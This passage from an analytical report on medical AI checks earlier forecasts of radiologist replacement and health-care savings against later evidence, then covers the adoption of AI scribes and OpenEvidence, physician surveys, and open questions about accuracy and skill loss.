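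Better AI may even be a reason to keep training people. Kay Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, argues that a doctor can't safely delegate a task without understanding it well enough to see when the machine is wrong. There is some evidence from another specialty that doctors' own skills fade when they use AI regularly. In a Polish study reported by The Decoder, doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies found precancerous growths in 22.4% of examinations done without it, down from 28.4% before they started using it. The study was observational, so other changes in those clinics may explain the drop.

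### What replacement would look like

The clearest sign that AI was replacing radiologists would be large numbers of scans that no radiologist reads. This became legal for one kind of scan in Europe in September 2026, when the German company Vara received a certificate for software that reports normal breast screening examinations without a radiologist's review. Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, says the certificate covers 32 countries. Most screening mammograms are normal, so the software could in principle remove far more reading than the Swedish trial did. But the certificate only permits this use, and the effect on radiologists' work depends on how many women's results are reported this way. Screening programmes would also have to accept that no human reader would catch a cancer the software missed.

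Software that drafts whole reports is a less direct route to replacing radiologists. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) covers Aidoc's First Read, which analyses chest X-rays and writes a preliminary report. The designation gives a company closer contact with the regulator and a faster review, but does not permit it to sell the product. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) describes a study of more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases, which Aidoc had released by the end of November. Specialists judged the reports without knowing which ones had been prepared with the software. The product was still investigational. If such tools come into use, the key measure will be how many scans a radiologist can report in an hour without missing more findings.

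Scans per radiologist can rise either because software is replacing radiologists or because a shortage leaves them overworked. Pay and vacancies help to tell the two apart. In a shortage, both rise along with the workload, as happened in the United States up to 2026. If software were replacing radiologists, there would be fewer vacancies and pay would fall behind that of other doctors. A drop in applications to train would be harder to interpret, because predictions like Hinton's can discourage medical students whether or not they are correct. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she worries about this effect.

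The effects would probably appear first where reading scans is most of the work, in overnight reporting, remote reading companies and breast screening. A hospital could cut its spending on outside reporting firms for years before it employed fewer radiologists itself. A change in Medicare's rule on the final reading would matter more than any single product, because American hospitals could then be paid for scans read only by software.

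## Forecasts of savings

The best-known forecast of savings from AI in medicine came from the consultancy Accenture, which estimated in 2017 that ten uses of AI could "potentially" save American health care $150 billion a year by 2026. Only $3 billion of that was to come from automated image diagnosis, so little of the forecast depended on replacing radiologists. The market-research firms ABI Research and IDC made bolder forecasts of what AI would achieve by 2021.

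### Accenture's ten applications

Accenture's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the "estimated potential annual benefits" of each application by 2026. The last column of the table is an inference from how Americans pay for health care and does not come from Accenture.

| Application | Benefit a year | Who would probably gain first |
|---|---|---|
| Robot-assisted surgery | $40bn | Hospitals |
| Virtual nursing assistants | $20bn | Hospitals and insurers |
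| Administrative workflow | $18bn | Hospitals and doctors' practices |
| Fraud detection | $17bn | Insurers |
| Fewer dosage errors | $16bn | Hospitals and insurers |
| Connected machines | $14bn | Hospitals |
| Finding participants for clinical trials | $13bn | Drug companies |
| Preliminary diagnosis | $5bn | Insurers |
| Automated image diagnosis | $3bn | Hospitals |
| Cybersecurity | $2bn | Anyone who holds patients' records |

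The items add up to $148 billion. A footnote limits the largest, robot-assisted surgery, to orthopaedics. Becker's Hospital Review left out this limit when it reprinted the list in *Top 10 AI applications in healthcare, as ranked by Accenture*.

Accenture consulted experts, insurers and care providers, and looked at market trends, clinical studies and economic effects. It assessed each application's impact, likelihood of adoption and value to the health economy, but published no formula or adoption rates. The $150 billion is close to a forecast if Accenture multiplied each benefit by a realistic chance of adoption, but it is a ceiling if Accenture assumed that everyone would adopt. The word "potentially" suggests a ceiling.

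Accenture published a few of its assumptions, which are easier to check than its total savings forecast. It assumed that surgical robots would shorten hospital stays by 21% and that virtual assistants would save 20% of nurses' time. The second figure came from Sense.ly, a company that sells a virtual assistant. Accenture also assumed that administrative tools such as voice-to-text transcription would save doctors 17% of their working time and nurses 51%.

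### The forecasts for 2021

ABI Research's *AI to Save Healthcare Sector US$52 Billion in 2021* (2018) forecast that hospitals "will save" that sum, $21 billion of it in North America. The savings depended on software that uses data from patient monitors to predict who needs attention. ABI expected 3.1 million monitors to supply this data in 2021, up from 53,000 at the end of 2017. Each monitor would therefore have to save about $16,800 that year, and ABI didn't explain how in its announcement.

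ABI also gave no way to measure the savings, so the evidence against its forecast is indirect. Research and Markets later estimated the world market for medical AI in 2021 at $6.1 billion. A saving of $52 billion from roughly one use of AI would have been more than eight times the spending on all uses. Hospitals would presumably have bought AI much faster if it had offered that return, so the forecast was almost certainly far too high.

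Becker's Hospital Review's *IDC Health Insights* lists among IDC's predictions for 2018 that AI would help nearly 20% of healthcare organisations, and 40% of drug companies and other life-science organisations, achieve productivity gains of 15 to 20% by 2021. Only 18.7% of American hospitals used AI for operational purposes in 2022, so nearly every one of them would have needed gains of that size for the forecast to hold. In *The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Healthcare Spending*, Sahni, Stein and colleagues (2023) judged from experience that fewer than 10% of healthcare organisations had fully integrated AI into their business, so a fifth of them can't have reached IDC's target, though a few may have.

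### Health spending in 2026

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the main American public insurance programmes, projects national health spending every year. In early 2018 it projected spending of $5.7 trillion in 2026, or 19.7% of the economy, AJMC reported. It now expects $6.0 trillion, or 18.7%, according to Rakshit, Telesford and colleagues in *How much is health spending expected to grow?*. The dollar figure is higher because the whole economy is larger in dollars, but the share is one percentage point lower. That point equals about $320 billion, more than twice Accenture's figure.

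There is little reason to credit AI with the lower-than-forecast spending. *Has the United States Bent the Health Care Cost Curve?* (Cutler and Klarnet, 2026) found that spending in 2024 was $977 billion, or 15%, below an older CMS forecast, from 2010. AI is not among the five causes it names, which include treatments that save money, weaker demand and slower growth in prices. Those causes explain between 68% and 84% of the gap, leaving at least $156 billion unexplained. The saving Accenture forecast would fit within that remainder, but the slowdown in spending began between 2005 and 2010, before the AI tools existed.

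Health spending also sped up again as AI spread. It grew 7.4% in 2023 and 7.2% in 2024, according to CMS's *National Health Expenditures 2024 Highlights*, and 7.3% in 2025, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *National Health Expenditures Continue to Rise*. CMS attributes the growth mostly to greater use of care and expensive drugs. According to MedTech Dive, a CMS economist said spending grew faster in 2025 than the agency had expected.

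AI could have saved money despite these totals. A rise in demand could hide a saving as large as Accenture's $148 billion, which is about 2.5% of spending in 2026, or roughly five months' growth. The individual items are a better test.

### Robots, fraud, trials and diagnosis

The $40 billion saving from orthopaedic robots looks too high on Accenture's own assumption of 21% shorter stays. If shorter stays were the only source of savings, orthopaedic stays would have to cost about $190 billion a year, a tenth of all American hospital spending. Every operation would also have to use a robot, and costs would have to fall in proportion to the length of stay, but the last days in hospital are usually the cheapest because the operation is over. Accenture may have counted other benefits, such as fewer repeat operations, but it didn't list them. Sahni and colleagues looked for hospital savings in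 nine areas, none of which was robotic surgery.

The $17 billion for fraud detection is more plausible. Sahni and colleagues describe a large insurer that trained a model on past claims to pick out suspicious doctors and hospitals, which its staff then investigated. The project helped cut the insurer's medical costs by about half a percent. Private insurers, Medicare and Medicaid spent about $3.7 trillion in 2024, and half a percent of that is $18 billion. But the half-percent figure comes from a single successful project, at an insurer that had unusually high costs to begin with.

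There is less evidence on clinical trials. ABI Research reported that Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital, earned a return of $10,500 per trial from software that finds suitable patients. At that rate, reaching the $13 billion a year that Accenture forecast would take more than 1.2 million trials a year. The comparison is unfair to Accenture in one respect, because it leaves out drug companies, which gain far more than hospitals if a trial finishes early.

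Preliminary diagnosis by AI was supposed to save money by steering patients away from expensive care, and Babylon's chatbot was an early attempt. Language models are far more capable, but *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) found that, across 200 cases, the tests and referrals they recommended cost 3.2 times as much as the doctors' choices. A doctor reviewing the recommendations might order fewer tests, but the result still suggests that following better diagnostic software won't automatically save money.

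### Minutes saved by AI scribes

AI scribes are the closest match to the administrative tools Accenture had in mind, and researchers have studied them in randomised trials. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), with 238 doctors in 14 specialties. A third got Microsoft's scribe, a third got one called Nabla, and the rest worked as usual. Over two months, doctors using Nabla cut their time per note by 41 seconds, from four and a half minutes, according to the trade magazine 24x7. The comparison group cut theirs by 18 seconds. The 23-second difference amounts to less than eight minutes a day for a doctor who sees 20 patients.

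A trial at the University of Wisconsin's health system found a larger effect, with each clinician spending 30 minutes less a day on documentation (UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*). Clinicians were also less exhausted, although their sense of professional fulfilment didn't rise significantly (Consultant360).

The largest study followed 1,809 clinicians who adopted scribes at five academic health systems. It wasn't randomised, so clinicians who expected to benefit may have been more likely to sign up. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled appointments, according to HIT Consultant (2026). Their total time in the records system fell by only 13.4 minutes, so some of the time saved seems to have gone to other work in the system. Lisa Rotenstein, one of the researchers, told TechTarget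 that the savings were "perhaps modest" but greater for some groups and for heavier users.

Accenture's 17% saving would be about 82 minutes of an eight-hour day. The five-system study found a saving one-fifth as large, and the Wisconsin trial found one a little over a third as large. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Accenture, because its figure also included prescriptions and test orders, which the scribes may not have handled. None of these studies tested Accenture's assumption that nurses would save 51% of their time, which is hard to believe because it amounts to about four hours of an eight-hour shift.

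TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* reports that AI scribes saved one large Californian medical group 15,000 hours in a year. The group used them 2.5 million times, so they saved only about 22 seconds per use, almost exactly the difference found at UCLA.

Saving a doctor's time saves money only if the hospital pays for fewer hours or the doctor does something useful with the time. In the five-system study, adopters each saw 0.49 more patients a week on average, or about 890 extra visits in total. These visits bring in income for the health systems and improve access for patients, but insurers and patients pay for them. Scribes hadn't led to more visits at Riverside, another American health system, according to Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes*. The UCLA researchers said that longer studies were still needed to measure the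 effect on costs (UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*).

### Fuller notes and higher bills

Scribes can also raise spending through billing. An American doctor bills an office visit at one of several levels, and a visit that involves more problems or harder decisions pays more. Doctors in a hurry leave things out of their notes and may then have to bill at a lower level. A scribe that records everything makes a higher level easier to justify. In the Wisconsin trial, scribes made notes more accurate for diagnosis billing, which supports the claim that they make notes more complete.

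Blue Health Intelligence, which analyses data for the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers, estimated that hospitals' AI-enabled billing had raised spending by $2.3 billion over three years, including at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care (HFMA's *Payer study* (2026)). The insurers pay these bills, so they have an interest in the result, and a link between AI use and higher bills doesn't prove that one caused the other. The increase is also small, at about $0.8 billion a year, or 0.05% of what private insurers spent in 2024, though the Blue Cross plans cover only some of the privately insured.

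The research firm Trilliant Health found that high-level outpatient codes became more common at six health systems after they introduced scribes. Its research chief, Allison Oakes, said that more accurate notes might be the reason (Healthcare Innovation's *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?*). The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the insurers' accusations "unsubstantiated" and offers another explanation, that patients are older and sicker.

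Insurers and hospitals agree that billing levels have risen, particularly in 2025, according to Axios. They disagree about the cause and about whether the new bills are inflated or the old ones were too low. The answer matters for judging whether hospitals have done anything wrong, but a higher bill adds the same amount to spending whether or not it is accurate.

Companies that make scribes advertise the extra income. Axios cites a case study of one product, Suki, that reports gains of up to $1,000 a month per clinician. If 300,000 clinicians gained that much, yearly bills would rise by $3.6 billion, a fifth of what Accenture expected administrative tools to save. Few clinicians will do as well as those in an advertised case, so the actual increase is probably much lower. Researchers at the University of Minnesota School of Public Health have begun a nationwide study of the question.

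### Why a hospital's saving may not lower spending

National health spending is what patients, insurers and the government pay. It differs from hospitals' costs, and either can fall without the other. Medicare, for instance, pays most hospitals a fixed amount per admission. If a surgical robot shortens the stay, the hospital keeps the savings and Medicare pays the same, at least until it revises its rates. If a scribe lets a doctor fit in another patient, the hospital earns more and national spending rises.

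Insurers can also save at a hospital's expense. *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (Jain, Cheatham and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm sold to insurers with the promise of saving $3 for every $1 spent, which it could do by refusing more requests for care. Hospitals may then buy AI to contest the refusals. Both purchases can make sense for the buyer while adding to the cost of the whole system.

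Jain and colleagues argue that hospitals favour tools that bring in money indirectly, because most AI tools earn no fee of their own. A hospital can justify the cost of an AI scribe by billing more fully or losing fewer staff to burnout. Kocher, Zhao and Duffy argue that AI will probably raise total costs in the short to medium term while most American doctors are paid for each service. The Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates health technology, reached a similar conclusion in October 2026 (Owens, 2026, in *The barriers to realizing AI's promise in health care*). It thinks that paying for patients' outcomes would give hospitals more reason to buy AI that lowers costs, but that no single payment method suits every use.

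Savings sometimes reach the people who pay. Cutler and Klarnet attribute 6% of the spending slowdown to prices that fell over time, such as those of medical imaging and of drugs that lost their patents. Passing on savings takes years and requires competition or a payer strong enough to insist on lower prices.

### "Could" and "will"

ABI and IDC forecast what AI "will" do by 2021. IDC's forecast was wrong, and ABI's very probably was too. Accenture's $150 billion total for 2026 was a claim about what was possible, so the absence of those savings doesn't refute it. A defender could say that the potential was real but that payment rules kept hospitals from using it. On that reading, the date added almost nothing to the estimate, since no outcome in 2026 could have counted against it.

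The assumptions behind the total can still be wrong. If AI tools could save 17% of doctors' time, doctors who used them should have saved close to that, but so far they have saved much less. Better AI scribes may eventually save that much, but Accenture said it had estimated the benefits "with current AI capabilities in mind", meaning those of 2017.

Sahni and colleagues made the most detailed later estimate. They too wrote that AI "could" save money, in their case $200 billion to $360 billion a year in 2019 dollars, or 5 to 10% of spending, within five years using existing technology. Three of the four authors worked for the consultancy McKinsey, and the fourth was David Cutler.

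Their method is much clearer than Accenture's. They divided the costs of hospitals, doctors' groups and insurers into categories, applied a percentage saving to each and subtracted the yearly cost of running the AI. Hospitals, for example, spent $508 billion on clinical labour in 2019, and the researchers expected better quality and safety to save $15 billion to $25 billion, mostly on that labour. Because few experiments existed, they based the percentages on their experience with clients, and they warned that their evidence was less rigorous than is usual in economics. They assumed full-scale adoption and left out set-up costs of 1 to 1.5 times the yearly saving, which would come to between $200 billion and $540 billion.

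Later estimates are larger still. McKinsey's *Future of US healthcare* estimates that improvements from AI and other sources could be worth 9 to 15% of national health spending. According to Healthcare Digital's *McKinsey Warns of 'Gathering Storm' in US Healthcare*, that includes 11 to 17% more gross revenue for hospitals and other providers, and a 5 to 11% cut in insurers' medical costs. Those costs are mostly payments to the same providers, so either side might achieve its full gain, but both can't unless patients or the government make up the difference.

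In September 2026 Sahni and other economists estimated in *JAMA* what it would take to keep health spending below 20% of the economy in 2034. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *A critical look at what initiatives can control US health care spending*, reports that spending would have to be $242 billion lower than CMS projects, and that over 60% of the maximum savings they identified come from AI. Levin-Scherz, a doctor who writes about employers' health insurance, doubts AI will save that much, because providers currently use it to justify higher bills and may keep any administrative savings. CMS's figures for 2034 will show whether spending stayed below 20%, but it will be as hard as it is now to tell how much of the result was due to AI, unless researchers compare spending on patients whose doctors use these tools with spending on similar patients whose doctors don't.

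## Language models and AI scribes, which few forecast

Most forecasts from 2015 to 2020 assumed that a hospital or health system would buy medical AI and that its staff would then use it. The tools that spread fastest after 2023 only partly followed this pattern. Many doctors started using large language models without waiting for their employers to buy them, while Menlo Ventures estimates that American healthcare organisations spent about $600 million on AI scribes in 2025.

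### OpenEvidence

OpenEvidence is an American service that answers clinicians' typed questions, which often describe a patient and ask what to do. The software searches a curated collection of medical literature, and a language model writes an answer from what it finds, with citations. The company licenses articles from leading journals, including the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026).

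In October 2026 Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published the first large study of who uses OpenEvidence and why. They analysed what about 950,000 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants asked between January 2024 and June 2026, using a language model to sort the questions by purpose and topic (Harvard Medical School, *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, 2026). The number of monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265, and users asked roughly 270 million questions in all. According to Jeannot's *OpenEvidence* (2026), 90% of users returned from one month to the next.

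Of the 952,008 clinicians who had used OpenEvidence at least once, 556,200 were doctors (Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026)). That is a little over half of the roughly one million doctors in the United States. If doctors made up the same share of users in June 2026 as over the whole period, about 410,000, or 40% of US doctors, used it that month.

The company's own figures are higher. beSpacific's *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool* quotes an NBC News report from May 2026 in which OpenEvidence representatives said that roughly 650,000 American doctors, almost two-thirds, actively used the service, more than the study found had ever used it. The company may have counted nurse practitioners and physician assistants too, or the researchers may have left out some accounts. The systematic review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* also cites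 the company's claim that over 40% of American doctors, about 400,000, consult OpenEvidence daily. The study found that about that many used it in a month.

The study is more reliable than OpenEvidence's announcements, but it isn't independent. Three of its authors work for the company, and the journal that published it belongs to a group that licenses content to OpenEvidence.

Adoption was wide by mid-2026, but intensity of use was moderate. Yesil (2026) reports in *950,000 Clinicians Rely on AI for Treatment Decisions* that the average user asked 39.5 questions a month by the end of the period, up from 18.0. This is about two per working day, or one for every ten patients if a doctor sees 20 a day. Similarly, most hospital doctors in a survey by Bagla (2026) reported using AI in under a quarter of their encounters with patients.

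About half of the questions (51.9%) were about clinical decisions. Treatment and management made up 33.1% of all questions and diagnosis only 13.9%. The share that fell outside a doctor's own specialty ranged from 35% for oncologists to 88% for emergency doctors. The 88% is probably less worrying than it sounds, because emergency doctors treat heart attacks, broken bones and infections, and questions about these may be counted under other specialties.

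Patel and colleagues also divided each group's share of the service's use by its share of the workforce. A ratio of 1 means a group uses the service in proportion to its size. The ratio was 2.54 for doctors within ten years of graduation and 1.84 for those still in specialist training. More than half of all doctors were users, so a ratio based only on the number of users could not go much above 1.8, even if everyone in a group used the service. The reported ratios presumably reflect how many questions each group asked.

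Oncologists and haematologists had the highest ratio of any specialty, at 2.00. Radiologists were near the bottom at 0.24, although forecasters had expected AI to arrive first in radiology.

### The American Medical Association's surveys

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covers AI of every kind. The association surveyed 1,692 doctors in January and February 2026, after similar surveys in 2023 and 2024. It listed possible uses of AI and asked doctors which ones they currently used in their practice.

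| Answer | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses AI for at least one purpose | 38% | 48% | 72% |
| Unsure which uses the practice offers | Not offered as an answer | 18% | 9% |
| No use | 62% | 34% | 19% |

The association's website reports the result under the headline *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*. The exact figure, 81%, combines the 72% who used AI with the 9% who were unsure what their practice offered. The report also describes 81% as double the share in 2023. Counting only physicians who used AI, the share nearly doubled, from 38% to 72%, so the 81% figure overstates the level of use more than its growth.

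The list of uses grew from 15 to 17 in 2026, which alone could have raised the share of doctors who reported using AI. The effect is probably small, because it would come from doctors who used AI only for the new purposes. Of the 1,692 respondents, 1,342 answered the question about use. If none of the others used AI, the share would be 57%, still above the 2024 figure. A larger uncertainty is whether doctors interested in AI were more likely to take part.

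The most common use, at 39%, was summarising medical research and standards of care, which is what OpenEvidence does. That figure is consistent with the estimate from the company's records that 40% of doctors used the service in June. Assistive diagnosis, the use that attracted the most attention before 2020, was at 17%.

Other surveys of how often doctors use AI have given confusing results. Doximity, which runs an online network for American doctors, has published several. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that 74% used AI daily in one survey, which it dates to March 2026. In August, Hughes (2026), in *Physicians want compensation boost from AI productivity gains*, reported that more than 65% used it daily or weekly for work. In November, "more than half" used it daily, according to Vaidya (2026) in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily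 fixture in physician workflows*.

The apparent fall in use during 2026 probably arose because Doximity asked different questions or different groups of doctors. A real fall is very unlikely given the growth in OpenEvidence's records. The safest conclusion is that more than half of the doctors who answer such surveys use AI every day.

### How many doctors use scribes

The association didn't ask about scribes by name, but it did ask about two closely related uses. It found that 28% of doctors used AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, and 30% used it to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. A doctor could do either by pasting text into a general chatbot, so the share using a scribe in early 2026 was probably somewhat below 30%, or roughly 300,000 doctors at most. Menlo's $600 million would come to about $2,000 a year for each of them, although nurses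 and other staff use scribes too.

Doctors expected use to keep growing. Among those who considered documentation tools relevant to their practice, 61% already used them or expected to within the year. For assistive diagnosis, the figure was 45%. The association's next survey can test these expectations if it keeps the same questions.

Large health systems have moved AI scribes from trials to general use. Northwestern Medicine, a hospital group in the Chicago area, is making Abridge's scribe available across the whole organisation (Pennic, 2026, *Abridge Unveils AI-Native Clinician Intelligence Platform with Enterprise-Wide Northwestern Medicine Rollout*). At Jefferson Health in Philadelphia, clinicians with a scribe finished their records up to 39% faster and cut their after-hours work on records by up to 16.6% (Bruce, 2026, *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health*).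 Both figures are best results, and the randomised trials found modest time savings.

### Outside the United States

In Britain, 25% of family doctors used generative AI in their clinical work in 2025, up from 20% a year earlier, according to Uppsala University's *One in Four UK GPs Now Using Generative AI in Clinical Practice* (2025). Charlotte Blease, who led the study, said that doctors used it because it helped and "not because anyone told them to". She was concerned that they were using it without training or oversight.

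Comparing the British 25% with the American 72% is misleading because the American figure includes specialists and covers 17 uses, some of which need not involve generative AI. The 39% of American doctors who use AI to summarise research is a closer match. By that comparison, British family doctors were not far behind, and the American survey came later.

OpenEvidence says that 1.2 million people use it outside the United States. According to Boing Boing, signing up requires the identification number that the American government issues to licensed providers. Foreign users must therefore get in some other way, and it is unclear how many are doctors. Some evidently are, since Jeannot advises Swiss doctors never to enter details that could identify a patient.

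The largest foreign figure comes from Heidi Health, a company that makes an AI scribe. *Heidi Health Releases Pressure Points 2026 Report on Global Clinical AI Adoption* (Pennic, 2026) reports that 83% of clinicians in the company's worldwide survey had adopted AI ahead of official policy. Because a vendor ran the survey, it probably reached many people who already use such products, and the result does not show that 83% of the world's clinicians use AI.

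Better evidence comes from a European university hospital, though it covers only that institution. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that runs on the hospital's own computers, inside its Epic records system, and answers questions using the patient's record, hospital documents and medical literature. In a month-long pilot, 28 doctors had 482 conversations with it, about 17 each. The hospital then opened it to everyone, and over five months 1,028 users had 14,910 conversations, or about three per user each month.

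More than half of the clinicians still used the assistant at least weekly. But average use was less than a fifth of what it had been in the pilot, probably because enthusiasts had volunteered for the pilot. A forecast that multiplied average use in the pilot by the number of staff would have been more than five times too high.

### Patients with chatbots

Patients' use of chatbots is harder to count than doctors' use of OpenEvidence. A general chatbot doesn't verify who its users are, so a question about chest pain may come from a patient, a relative or a student. According to the American Medical Association, American doctors assume that patients use AI for health questions, and most think this is fine for general information. But nearly half said they would never want patients to use AI to interpret radiology or pathology results.

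In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults, respondents were often unsure whether AI played any part in their care. Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026) report in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* that 72% thought it extremely or very important for a doctor to tell them when it did.

The chatbots that patients use may also be less safe than those built for doctors. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test*, cite an earlier test in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant for consumers, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of true emergencies. When they gave the same 60 invented cases to OpenEvidence, which is built for doctors, it erred towards caution. That can lead to unneeded emergency department visits, which cost money, but missing an emergency is much worse.

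### Why these tools spread quickly

Language models probably spread quickly mainly because doctors could start using them without anyone else's approval. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) describes doctors who use OpenEvidence as often bypassing the IT departments that normally control their software. Two-thirds of the hospital doctors in Bagla's survey had taken up AI without any institutional oversight. A doctor with a licence and a phone could avoid the budgets, contracts and connections to other systems that slowed imaging programs.

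Being free to doctors also helped OpenEvidence spread. Drug and device companies pay for it by advertising. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2025 and $12 billion a year later, according to Boing Boing. Those valuations gave it a strong incentive to seek users before revenue.

Most of these tools also needed no FDA authorisation. American law exempts some software that advises doctors, provided they can check the basis for its advice, and software that only drafts notes is not ordinarily a medical device. This probably helped the tools less than the fact that nobody had to buy them, since imaging companies obtained hundreds of authorisations but sold far less software than forecast.

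The tools also fitted doctors' existing work. Doctors have always looked things up or asked a colleague, and they have to write notes whether or not software helps. Digital records have also given them more to read. In the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Doctors are embracing AI, with reservations*, Joel Gordon, a family doctor and IT chief at the University of Wisconsin's health system, compares the length of a patient's chart to *Moby Dick*, and an emergency doctor has only minutes to read the chart.

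OpenEvidence's own data help to separate these reasons. The service is free to any licensed doctor, whatever their specialty, yet oncologists used it, relative to their numbers, more than eight times as much as radiologists or ophthalmologists did. Price and permission can't explain that difference, but it can be explained by the kind of work each specialty does. Oncologists choose between drugs based on new trials, while radiologists mostly need help with images, which a literature search doesn't provide.

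Scribes are a harder test because hospitals usually buy them. If AI tools spread quickly only because doctors could start using them without waiting for a hospital to buy them, scribes should have spread slowly. The association's surveys measure how much each use grew between 2024 and 2026, but the last column, which shows who usually has to act before a doctor can begin, is an inference.

| Use of AI | 2024 | 2026 | Who usually acts first |
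|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% | The doctor |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% | The hospital or practice |
| Discharge instructions, care plans, progress notes | 20% | 30% | Either |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% | The hospital or practice |
| Billing codes, charts, visit notes | 21% | 28% | The hospital or practice |
| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 17% | Either |
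| Translation | 14% | 18% | Either |

The use that a doctor can most easily start alone grew most, by 26 points, and the one closest to scribes grew by only seven, which supports the explanation. But chart summaries grew second most, although software normally needs access to the hospital's records to write them. Records-system vendors can add such features to a product that the hospital already has, which removes most of the purchasing decision. Translation is also a counterexample, since its use grew by only four points even though anyone can translate a sentence with a free chatbot.

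Hospitals had reasons to buy scribes, which can produce fuller notes and higher bills and which appeal to doctors tired of paperwork. The notes are also easy to check, because the doctor reviews each one soon after the consultation, while memory is fresh. Radiotherapy software that outlines tumours, whose output is also easy to check, spread under similar conditions. Jena contrasts OpenEvidence's rapid growth with the spread of electronic health records, which hospitals adopted slowly until the government intervened. Scribes seem to have spread at a speed between the two.

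### Forecasts that came close

The Topol Review included speech recognition among its ten technologies in 2019, and earlier lists from Accenture and Frost & Sullivan included transcription and automated documentation. All three forecasters foresaw that AI would help with paperwork at least four years before hospitals bought scribes in large numbers, but none gave a checkable forecast of how many doctors would use such tools.

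IDC was years too early in forecasting that AI would help doctors choose cancer treatments by 2018, but it was right about the kind of help doctors wanted and about one of the specialties that wanted it most. In 2026 oncologists used OpenEvidence more heavily than any other specialty, and doctors overall asked about treatment more than any other topic. Patel and colleagues counted only questions, however, so we can't tell from their work what share of cancer patients AI helped to treat or whether fewer of them died.

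IBM's marketing for Watson, which emphasized the medical literature, also came close to describing a product like OpenEvidence. OpenEvidence does much more of what that marketing described, and it answers questions asked in ordinary language in any specialty.

BIS Research forecast personal health assistants, and Accenture forecast virtual nursing assistants. Both anticipated a demand from patients that general chatbots now meet, but neither foresaw that the assistant would be a general product that also writes emails and computer code.

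The JASON scientists gave the best account of why such tools might spread. In 2017 they described frustration with medical systems and familiarity with consumer services, which are good reasons to expect a doctor to try a free service on a phone but weak reasons to expect a hospital to install an imaging program. JASON did not predict that doctors would try such services.

### Use and quality of care

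These counts don't measure whether patients do better. Patel and colleagues did not assess whether OpenEvidence's answers were correct or changed anyone's treatment. In the association's survey, 76% of doctors thought AI gave them an advantage in caring for patients, up from 65% in 2023, but the radiologists who expected AI to reduce biopsies were also optimistic, and they had not yet tried it.

Frequent use is some evidence that a tool is useful, since doctors who found its answers worthless would presumably stop asking. But doctors can judge whether an answer is quick and clear much more easily than whether it is right, especially outside their own specialty, where help is most valuable and mistakes are hardest to notice.

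Jeannot points out that most published evaluations of such tools test diagnosis or exam questions, while doctors mostly ask about treatment. Little is known about how reliable the tools' advice is on which drug to give and at what dose. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) reports that OpenEvidence's errors included a dangerously high dose and misread research. These examples show that serious errors occur but don't establish how common they are.

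The citations in OpenEvidence's answers make errors easier to find if doctors read the cited sources. An editorial published with the *JAMA* study warned that the software may misinterpret a source it cites, or cite one that doesn't apply to the patient. Checking also takes time, and a fifth of the doctors in the Doximity survey that Hughes reported said AI had already raised expectations of their productivity.

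It is also unclear whether doctors chose the most accurate tool. Researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group, compared OpenEvidence and another medical product, UpToDate Expert AI, with general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. According to EMARKETER, the general models gave better answers to 100 questions from doctors, judged on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. Spichak (2026) reports the companies' objections. Daniel Nadler, a co-founder of OpenEvidence, complained of data contamination, meaning that the general models may have been trained on the test material. UpToDate said that the study had a small sample, could not be reproduced and lacked a rigorous standard for correct answers.

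Nadler's objection is stronger for published exam questions than for questions gathered from doctors. UpToDate's objection is harder to dismiss, because the researchers released only a sample of the doctors' questions. Even so, the result does not support the assumption that a medical product must be more accurate than a general one. Doctors may have chosen OpenEvidence for its citations or price, or because their colleagues knew it.

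The effect on doctors' skills may take years to appear. In the association's survey, 88% of respondents were at least mildly concerned about losing skills, with greater concern among those with less than ten years in practice. OpenEvidence's heaviest users are also early in their careers. *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, from the AAMC, which represents American medical schools, describes research suggesting that overuse of AI can weaken critical thinking and clinical skills.

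Nonalgorithmic, a site by the physician Azra Bihorac, proposes a direct test. Researchers would give trainee doctors the same problems without the tool at the start and end of their training, and record how often the trainees check the tool's answers against a source. They would also need to compare these trainees with others who rarely use AI, since almost everyone improves during training.

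## The errors the forecasts share

The table compares ten forecasts made between 2015 and 2018 with what happened, ordered by due date. A forecast held if the result reached the stated figure on time, and failed if the result fell clearly short. Four can't be judged, either because nobody measured the same thing at the due date or because no result could have counted against the forecast.

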